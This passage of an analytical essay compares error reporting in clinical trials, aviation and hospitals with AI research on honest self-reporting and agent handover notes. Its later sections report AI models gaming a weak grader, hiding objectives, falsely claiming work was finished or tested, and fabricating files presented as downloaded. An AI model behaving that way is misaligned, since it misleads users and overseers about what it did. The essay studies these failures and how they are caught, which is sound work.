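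| Journal | Trials | Early protocol public | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 86% | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 54% | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 13% | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0% | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
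| *BMJ* | 3 | 0% | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| All five | 67 | 43% | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

These trials had 97 planned primary outcomes. The published reports left out 19 and demoted another four to secondary outcomes. They also left out 45% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Only about 14% of all added outcomes were declared as new, and more than half of those declarations were in *JAMA*.

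Journals where more trials had public protocols tended to report primary outcomes more accurately. This may be because authors are more careful when others can check their work, but five journals are too few to establish that, and secondary outcomes don't follow the same pattern.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted the letters they received online, and *Annals* also printed two. *The Lancet* gave readers only two weeks to submit letters, and took an average of 150 days to publish the team's letters, most of which it printed. Only one of the 58 trial reports, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

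### The journals' and authors' objections

The editors of *Annals* argued that registry entries are often outdated, vague or wrong, and that the protocol is a better guide to what researchers planned. A vague entry can make an honest report seem to depart from the plan. But Goldacre and colleagues had used registry entries only where they could find no early protocol, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one. One of the five reports stated that its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement. In April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

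*Annals* also objected that plans can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but the project had not criticised anyone for changing a plan and saying so. The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who had tested blood-pressure drugs, argued more convincingly. They replied that they had fixed their analysis before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, so they could not have picked the outcomes that favoured one. That is a good defence against a charge of cherry-picking, but readers can weigh it only if the researchers report what changed and when.

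Two journals blamed missing outcomes on a lack of space. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the same reports included an average of 5.4 unplanned outcomes. One team in *The Lancet* said the word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its report included 16 unplanned results. Lack of space may justify leaving out a table, but a sentence listing the missing outcomes would fit in almost any report.

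Other authors complained about how the project counted outcomes. A trial in the *BMJ* had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and the project counted each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared additions. The *BMJ*'s three trials had 25 in total, so the journal's average of 8.3 per trial seems to come mostly from this one. Without this counting rule, researchers could report whichever month looked best, but the rule also means that the 365 additions the project counted were not 365 separate decisions to depart from a plan.

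*Annals* and several authors said that the discrepancies did not affect the main findings. Goldacre and colleagues accept that not every discrepancy changes a trial's overall result, but they argue that tolerating undeclared changes leaves room for misrepresentation. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 changes that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* reports that 6 of 16 did. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not proof that the authors were hiding something.

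The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the report with the plan. The comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial, and more than half of the trials had no public early protocol. The journal also wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although it was listed as a CONSORT endorser. It gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors in the team's work, and the team concluded that the journal was wrong about all of them. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it ended. The team was judging its own work, but it had published its data so that others could check. It acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

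In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from 20 teams of authors. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three others thought their mistake was failing to update the registry, but updating it would have changed the plan to match the report and made the discrepancy harder to find.

### Whether authors now declare more

In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined every version of the registry entries for 292 trials from German university hospitals. In 161 trials (55%), a primary outcome changed after the trial began. Many of these changes were small, such as adding who would record a patient's seizures, but 67 trials added, dropped, promoted or demoted an outcome. Only two of the 161 reports mentioned a change. In 41 trials, the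 latest registry entry matched the report, so a reader would have had to open older versions to notice the change.

These trials ended between 2009 and 2017, mostly too early for COMPare to have influenced them. COVID-19 treatment trials are a better test of its influence because they began after 2019. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 had switched a primary outcome and that 16 of those 104 reports justified the switch. Researchers ran these trials in a hurry, so they may have changed their plans more often than usual, but haste doesn't explain why so few reports gave a reason.

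There is little sign, including in broader surveys, that authors declare outcome changes more often than they did, but nobody has measured this in the same way before and after 2019. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles and found primary-outcome discrepancies in between 29% and 37% of studies, with no clear trend over time. Its search ended in December 2019, and 57 of the articles didn't report whether authors had disclosed the discrepancies. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of digestive and liver disease, found major discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials, though trials published in 2020 had fewer. The 2025 version of CONSORT is too new for these studies to have tested.

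Many trials can't be checked. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* started with 559 published trials and excluded 170. Four had no registry entry, 92 were registered only after the trial ended, and 74 had no clear description of the primary outcome. A primary outcome registered only as "pain", for example, would match a report of pain on any scale at any time.

### Deviations during a trial

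Researchers can also depart from a plan without changing it, for instance when a clinic misses a patient's scheduled blood test. RAPS (2025), a society for people who work in regulation, reports that the rules of the FDA, the US drug regulator, don't define or classify such deviations. The FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) proposes a common system, with a separate category for "important" deviations. In *Protocol Deviations*, Shah (2026) still described the FDA document as a non-binding draft in March 2026.

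According to the FDA's official notice, under the draft the doctors running a trial report deviations to its sponsor and to the ethics board overseeing it, and the sponsor reports them to the regulator. People could disagree about what is important, as with CONSORT's new wording. But these reports go to organisations with a duty to assess them and the power to ask for more, whereas a declaration in a journal article depends on readers noticing it.

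### Who compares the report with the plan

CONSORT has probably improved trial reporting somewhat. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, which found that reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items, although better journals may be more likely to endorse it. But endorsement wasn't enough to ensure that reports declared changes to outcomes. An outside team found the discrepancies in the five journals by comparing each report with its plan.

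Giving peer reviewers the registered outcomes may not be enough to prevent undeclared changes either. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) recruited 13 leading journals for a stepped-wedge trial in which the journals began sending reviewers the registered outcomes for each paper. Agreement between registered and published outcomes was 6 percentage points lower with the new practice, with a margin of error from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial found no sign of one. Some reviewers, who already had a whole paper to assess, may not have looked closely at the registered outcomes.

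*Discrepancy review* (2022) tested having one reviewer only compare each manuscript with its registered plan. Authors addressed most of these reviewers' comments. This was a feasibility study of 21 manuscripts at two journals, with no comparison group, so it shows that journals can work this way but not how many discrepancies the practice would prevent.

Software could make the comparison much cheaper. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used language models to compare trials' registered outcomes with the results later posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. The models found 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones, for $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Journal articles are harder to check because their authors describe outcomes in their own words. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether small open models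 could tell if a planned outcome and a reported one were the same. The best model scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and three models voting together scored 0.78. Larger models would probably do better, but people find this difficult too. Holst and colleagues' reviewers agreed far less often when comparing a registry entry with an article than when comparing two versions of an entry.

Finding a discrepancy also doesn't correct it, as what happened to the 58 letters shows. A journal can get one corrected much more easily before publication, when it can send the paper back and ask the authors to explain what changed. Goldacre and colleagues point out that checking for discrepancies would take editors less time than it took the project team, because an editor who suspects one can ask the authors, while the team had to be almost certain before writing a letter.

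## Reporting one's own errors without punishment

A journal editor can find an undeclared change by comparing a manuscript with its plan, but many errors leave no record to check. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and the patient is fine, the hospital will probably learn of it only if she tells somebody, and she may expect trouble if she does. Nobody at Boeing admitted to opening the door plug. For fifty years American aviation has tried to address this by having people report their errors to an agency that can't punish anyone.

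### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. According to its current policy, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA decided that it would learn more if NASA received and processed the reports. NASA has done so under an agreement since August 1975, and its system is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a safety problem, including one they caused.

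Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, and she levels off at 10,400 because she set an instrument wrongly. She describes this on NASA's form, which has a strip for her name and contact details. NASA can use these to ask her questions. It then time-stamps the strip, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify her or others involved. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the report, and its regulation 14 CFR 91.25 forbids using the report to penalise her.

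The FAA may still hear about the climb from the controller and open a case. The returned strip then serves as her proof that she reported it. The FAA treats the report as a sign of "a constructive attitude" and will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all four of these conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
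3. In the five years before it, no FAA enforcement action had found that she broke aviation law or regulations.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still find that she committed a violation. She would keep her licence, but the finding would disqualify her from another waiver for five years. The waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because it appears only in an advisory circular, which doesn't have the force of law. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

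Confidentiality has exclusions too. If a report describes a crime, NASA forwards it, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. It forwards accident reports, also with names, to the NTSB and the FAA. NASA tells people not to submit either kind. A report to NASA also does not replace any other report that the rules require. The FAA states that confidentiality has not been breached under NASA's management, and this record probably reassures nervous pilots more than the wording of the policy does.

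Excluding deliberate violations from the waiver makes sense, since otherwise a pilot could fly low over a friend's house on purpose and avoid the penalty by filing a report. But it also excludes people who knowingly take a shortcut because everyone on their shift does. The operators at Texas City who routinely filled the tower above the gauge's range did something similar. In aviation, someone in their position could report the practice confidentially, but could still be penalized if the FAA found out some other way.

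### Hazards but not rates

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an early volume of about 400 reports a month. By 2025 the average was 11,000 a month, or 132,000 a year, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, cites a federal notice from that year with a lower figure of 100,000 a year, perhaps because it was rounded or older.

Nobody would conclude that flying has become 27 times as dangerous. People can now file online, and organisations can forward reports directly from their own internal systems. The number of reports depends on two things:

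reports = events × share of events that somebody reports

NASA knows only the left-hand side. If reports of altitude errors double, pilots may be making twice as many errors or reporting twice as large a share of them. (Even this is a simplification, since two pilots can report the same event.)

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate reporting programme declined during 2025. The foundation suggested that the season, better training or safer flying might be responsible, but cautioned that employees might have taken part less. AIN thought lower participation could be the likelier explanation, because reports to NASA had stayed high.

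The waiver probably also skews which errors get reported. A pilot has much more to gain from filing within ten days if she thinks a controller noticed her mistake, so errors that show up on radar may be overrepresented.

None of this matters much for finding hazards. Suppose three pilots report that a sign at one airport sent them towards the wrong runway. The FAA can send someone to look at the sign whether it confused three pilots that year or three hundred. NASA tells the FAA about urgent hazards as soon as it has removed the names from the reports. It also runs a database that anyone can search and publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter, which is read about 1.5 million times a year, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026).

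In principle, researchers could estimate the share of altitude errors that goes unreported by counting the errors on radar and looking for matching reports. But matching would be difficult because NASA deletes the details that might identify the people involved, and this anonymity brings in more reports.

### How much harm hospitals record

Patients' medical records contain a second account of events in hospitals, so outsiders can use them to estimate the share that staff don't report. The US health department's inspector general has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

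HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined 302 cases in which care had harmed patients. Nurses and doctors had found these cases by reviewing the records of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. Investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each case. The hospitals answered for 293 cases and had captured 40 of them, or 14%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the investigators asked two years after the events and some hospitals may not have found or released every report.

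The second study repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) summarises that study's method and main result.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
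| Unclear | No such category | 16% |
| Where hospitals could have captured them | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |

The second study became known for finding that hospitals missed half of all harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* mentions cases where it was unclear whether hospitals had captured the harm. The other half includes these cases, so the captured share is somewhere between 35% and 51%.

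That is still a clear improvement on 14%, but it doesn't necessarily mean that staff speak up more often. Hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients, and neither method requires anyone to report their own mistake. The first study was narrower, covering incident reporting systems, although some of these were specialised logs, for example of infections.

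In the first study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. Staff reported every fall but only 1 of the 17 events related to catheters. A hospital that set its priorities by counting incident reports would have spent its money on preventing falls and largely overlooked the events related to catheters.

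### Why staff did not report

The 2012 study asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, they thought staff had not believed there was anything to report. The most common explanations were that no error was apparent, the harm was an expected side effect, or the harm was slight. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

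The explanations in the 2025 study were similar. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives them as shares of the missed events:

- Staff did not consider 46% to be harm, and described them as known complications or side effects.
- They found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease.
- For 16%, reporting was not standard practice. Several hospitals required it only for serious injury or death.
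- They said that 8% should have been captured.
- Another 4% came to light after the patient had gone home.

Neither list includes fear of punishment. This is weak evidence that fear is rare, because the 2012 explanations came from administrators, and nurses who hide mistakes from their managers are unlikely to tell them why. Hospitals also had little reason to tell a federal inspector that their staff feared punishment.

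Many of these events were not anyone's mistake, so the 86% is not the share of errors that staff concealed. Doctors who reviewed the 2018 cases thought better care could have prevented 43% of them.

The explanations suggest that protection from punishment wouldn't be enough to get hospital staff to report. A nurse who regards bleeding as a normal risk of a blood thinner doesn't think she has done anything wrong, so she won't fill in a form, however safe it is to do so. She needs to know that the hospital wants bleeding reported. In 2012 HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events, and in 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm. A pilot who leaves her assigned altitude has less to interpret, because she can compare that altitude with her instruments.

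Staff may also doubt that a report will achieve anything. Of the 40 reports in the first study, five led to a change in policy. In the second, the inspectors could trace what happened after 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. Neither study tested whether so little follow-up discourages reporting, but it very likely does.

Hospitals often didn't pass on the events they captured, even when reporting was compulsory. In the second study, hospitals had to report 15 of the captured events to the state or to a system required by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, but they reported only five. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an event didn't meet the criteria, and others couldn't establish whether they had reported it. HHS OIG recommended that CMS make hospital inspectors prioritize the rule on tracking and preventing harm. According to HHS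 OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, that recommendation was closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

### Why good wards can record more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, joined a project on drug errors in hospitals. Medical investigators counted the errors, while she surveyed the staff about their teams. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, the investigators detected more errors where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit higher ratings. Edmondson had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships.

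Edmondson concluded that the number of reported errors depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them, not that good teamwork caused errors. She also concluded that this willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

Suppose one ward makes 40 drug errors in a month and its staff report 30 of them. Another makes 80, but its staff are afraid of their manager and report only 16. The second ward appears to make about half as many errors as the first, although it makes twice as many. If the hospital gives a prize for the fewest reported errors, the second manager will win it, and the first will learn to discourage reports.

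Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that a nurse who had made a mistake recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Wards of the same hospital differed in this way, and Edmondson attributes the differences to particular doctors and nurse managers. If she is right, a hospital can't create openness just by announcing a no-blame policy.

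Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson arrived at her explanation after the result had surprised her. Perhaps the well-led units also had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would give staff more chances to make mistakes. The study also couldn't show whether the open units made fewer errors in total, because nobody could count the unreported ones. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a low count of reported errors means few errors were made. A hospital that starts to treat staff who report errors better should expect the count to rise, and needs an independent check, such as a review of a random sample of medical records, to tell whether care has become worse.

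### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

AI developers face a similar problem in training, because a model that earns a lower score for admitting a shortcut may learn not to mention it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers sent another message asking for a "confession" that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

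Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. The arrangement is more lenient than the FAA's, which offers no waiver for deliberate violations. Because the model keeps its gains, confessions expose bad behaviour without preventing it, as OpenAI acknowledges.

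In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

Another experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of some other length. An equally weak grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. According to OpenAI, this happened because a true admission, with evidence, is easier to produce than a convincing lie.

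The research was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept. Most of the model's failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or it had not recognised its mistake, much as hospital staff failed to report harm that they didn't see as harm. In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that further training generally made admissions more explicit, but the model did worse on a test of admitting to deliberate underperformance. In most of those failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why. They also warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

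These tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about it afterwards. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) tested a harder case, in which models had hidden objectives and lied about them when questioned. After being trained to admit factual errors, the models disclosed these objectives reliably enough for questioning to score 0.98 out of 1 at detecting them, compared with 0 without the training.

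## Handover notes written by AI systems

AI systems write notes for whoever takes over unfinished work, and that reader may act on them without asking any questions. Coding agents leave such notes for their own later sessions, and language models draft handovers and discharge summaries for doctors and nurses. Developers have published much advice about the coding notes but few measurements. Researchers have studied the hospital notes more thoroughly, but they have mostly measured the text itself or the time it took to write, and have hardly ever tested what the next doctor or nurse understood.

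### A shift with no memory of the last one

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares an agent's sessions to shifts of engineers who arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and controls what it reads.) Anthropic found that even its Opus 4.5 model could not build a good copy of the chat site claude.ai from a short description.

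The agent tended to attempt the whole site at once. It often filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in, halfway through a feature it had not documented. The agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the site to work again. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the site existed and declare the job finished. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post with the same title, adds that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

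Anthropic's remedy begins with a session used only for setup. The agent writes a script for starting the site, creates a progress file, makes a first commit and lists the site's features. The list for the chat site had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it. To test the "New Chat" button, for example, an agent has to click it and check that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar. Every feature is initially marked as failing.

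*Seven Mental · 心智七篇* and JR Academy both describe Anthropic's method. Together, their accounts give roughly this routine for each later session:

1. Read the progress file and the history of commits.
2. Start the site and test that it still works before writing anything new.
3. Pick one feature marked as failing and build it.
4. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. Change its mark to passing, which is the only part of the list the agent may edit.
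6. Commit the change and update the progress file.

The progress file and the commits record events, while the feature list records the state of the site. The next session therefore gets both, unlike the day shift at Texas City or the supervisors at Buncefield.

Marking everything as failing also means that an untouched entry reads as unfinished work. At Continental Express, the night supervisor saw a blank card and released a plane with 47 screws missing. If an agent forgets to update its feature list, the only harm is that the next session wastes some time on a feature that already works.

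The list is less reliable after a feature has been marked as passing. Suppose one session gets the search box working and a later one breaks it while changing the sidebar. The list will still show the search box as passing, just as the inspectors' approval of Boeing's door plug still stood after the bolts were gone. The test at the start of a session will reveal the fault only if it covers the search box. An agent can also mark a feature as passing without testing it.

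All of this advice comes from Anthropic's own experiments. The company doesn't report how many projects succeeded with and without the progress file, so nobody can say how much the file contributes.

### Fewer handovers with newer models

Some of these handovers turned out to be unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached the limit of its context window, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers responded by starting a fresh agent with only a written handover. The alternative was compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a conversation so that the same agent can continue, but this didn't stop the habit.

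In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so its agents could build an application in one continuous session, with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh starts had become "dead weight". HSE similarly recommends that industry finish maintenance within one shift.

Compaction is still a kind of handover, because the agent continues from a summary that may have left something out. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Its hosted service for running agents therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the agent can read any part of it. An omission then does less damage, provided the agent detects that something may be missing and checks the log. Anthropic reports that the new design made agents respond sooner, but gives no figures on how often they consult the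 log or what they miss.

Anthropic has published one measurement of how much a model's own notes help. When models could keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as that of the older Opus 4.8. Each model wrote these notes for itself, and such notes could help their author while making little sense to anyone else.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the agent's stored notes. Users can review the changes before they take effect or let the process make them automatically. The announcement doesn't measure the effect of dreaming. A useful test would check whether the process corrects a false note that several sessions have repeated, or treats the repetition as confirmation.

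### Why Anthropic added a separate evaluator

Agents that judged their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of what it has just built. Anthropic's system for building applications therefore has a separate tester alongside the planner and the builder.

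In the first version, before each stretch of work, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as done. They set 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games. The tester then clicked through the running program as a user would, and the builder had to try again if the work didn't meet them.

Separating the roles was not enough. In early runs the tester found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer in charge read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. The grading became reasonable after several rounds of this.

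Anthropic's only side-by-side comparison is one pair of runs with Opus 4.5, both given the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro games. The agent working alone produced a program in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three agents together produced one with a working game, but cost more than 20 times as much. One pair of runs can't show how often the extra agents help. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tester.

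When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer simplified the system and had the tester check the work only after the builder had finished. In a music program, the tester found a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. The engineer judged from a few projects that a tester is worth paying for when a task is at the edge of what the model can do, but not when the model can do it reliably alone.

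### Whether final reports match the work

Without a tester, the user depends on the agent's own account. *AgentSWE* found several reports by recent models that contradicted the models' own logs. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on 200 tasks with some obstacle in the way. Although the instructions never encouraged lying, the agents frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to a different source of information, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several models made up a file and presented it as one they had downloaded.

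Developers report some measurements of this kind in system cards, the documents they publish about testing a new model. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

That is a large improvement on the same test. But the test presumably concentrates on situations where models are more likely to mislead, since Sonnet 4.6 is very unlikely to have misled its users in two-thirds of its everyday reports. If so, 4.6% is not the share of ordinary reports that are dishonest either.

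Anthropic also examined 886 sessions of everyday coding work by a near-final version of Mythos 5. Claude screened them for behaviour that would be surprising in a competent employee, and staff then sorted the results. They found 16 cases, about one for every 55 sessions, in which the model claimed to have finished or checked something when it hadn't. In another 41 cases it stated an unverified guess as fact.

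These counts come from real work, so they are more informative about daily use than a test designed to tempt the model. They are probably too low, because a false claim that sounds plausible to a user may also convince Claude, which did the screening. The screening would have been more convincing if people had also read a random sample of the sessions that Claude cleared.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers how often the model's written reasoning mentions how someone will grade or monitor the model. A model that reasons this way might slant a report to please the grader, but this measure doesn't compare any report with the work it describes.

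### Notes from the emergency department

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues compared AI-written notes with doctors' notes about the same patients, who were moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. They had records from 1,600 patients and used most of them to train a version of Llama 2, a small model by today's standards. Ordinary software copied in test results, medicines and vital signs, and the model wrote the history and the plan.

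Three emergency doctors then rated the AI-written note and the doctor's note for each of 50 patients. They judged how safe the AI-written note would be if it replaced the doctor's note and nobody corrected it.

| Average rating out of 5 | AI-written | Doctor-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
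| Safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

None of the ratings was a 1 for safety, which would have meant a threat to life. But the reviewers gave the AI-written notes a 2 for missing information in 13 of the 150 ratings, and for faulty logic in 11. No doctor's note scored that low on either point. The reviewers recorded five hallucinations, or invented statements, and considered all of them nearly harmless.

On automated measures, by contrast, the AI-written notes scored well above the doctors'. Some of these measured how closely a note resembled a version the researchers had edited, and the researchers had trained the model on notes edited the same way. Another rewarded agreement with the source notes. Doctors lose points when they abbreviate or add things they know that are not in the record, even though what they add may be valuable to the receiver.

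The three reviewers had helped to design the system and prepare its training data, and the research team included staff of the company Abstractive Health. One could reasonably expect the reviewers to favour the AI-written notes, which makes their lower ratings of those notes more credible.

In early 2024, doctors at another emergency department tried GPT-4 with the I-PASS format. *Generative artificial intelligence summaries* reports safety concerns in 6% of 50 cases. Doctors noted six omissions of medicines, test results or other essential details. In eight cases they disagreed with the model's description of matters such as the patient's stability. I-PASS starts with the severity of the illness, so a model that follows the format has to judge severity even if the record doesn't state it.

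### What newer hospital summaries leave out

The main weakness of AI-written notes is still that they leave information out, although most of the newer research concerns discharge summaries, which go to the doctors who treat a patient after a hospital stay. At a Dutch hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones a doctor had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI-written summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both clinicians reviewing a pair trusted the AI-written summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%.

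*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyses 147 comments from ten doctors who used AI summaries of patients' records. When the doctors found inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate", a one-word error that could have led a doctor to treat it too aggressively.

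*AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford, 2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors received a draft summary for each of their patients every morning. In feedback on 100 drafts, the doctors reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They thought 88 of the drafts could do no harm as written and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford reports that 21 had potential for mild harm, but this is probably a misprint for 11, which would bring the total to 100.

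That draft correctly recorded that a patient had switched from an antibiotic drip to tablets. It left out that the nine-day treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent an unrelated problem. A family doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so experts can disagree about whether the same omission matters.

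Readers find far more omissions when software helps them search. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that compares a summary with the patient's record and lists the ten most likely omissions. Two clinicians independently reviewed these lists for 25 AI-written summaries, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries.

The contrast with Stanford's 25% may partly reflect differences between the systems that wrote the summaries. But the Stanford doctors also had to notice omissions themselves, while the two clinicians had a list of candidates to check. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 listed omissions meaningful, but both agreed on only 71 of those. There is also no human benchmark for the 24 out of 25, and doctors' own summaries might be no better, given how much the Dutch surgeons left out of their reports.

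Using another language model to look for omissions worked less well. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the clinicians agreed on at least one omission in only 12 of the 25 summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness "omission blindness", and human readers have it too.

### When doctors and nurses edit the draft

Hospitals usually rely on the person who signs a draft to correct it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at three hospitals in Taiwan. Software gathers each patient's data, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the handover section by section, and a nurse reviews it before pressing "Confirm".

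The model must use only the data provided. For several sections, it must also state when there is nothing to report, a rule similar to one the refinery operators in Durban followed. One such statement is "No wound assessment records available", which makes clear that a record is missing without implying that the patient has no wound.

The time nurses needed for each patient's document fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. The before-and-after study had only one month of baseline data, and the hospitals reorganised the form at the same time. The total times are more trustworthy than the split between drafting and review, because the model's drafting time is about 15% of the nurses' review time for every hospital, shift and month. This suggests that the researchers calculated one from the other instead of measuring both.

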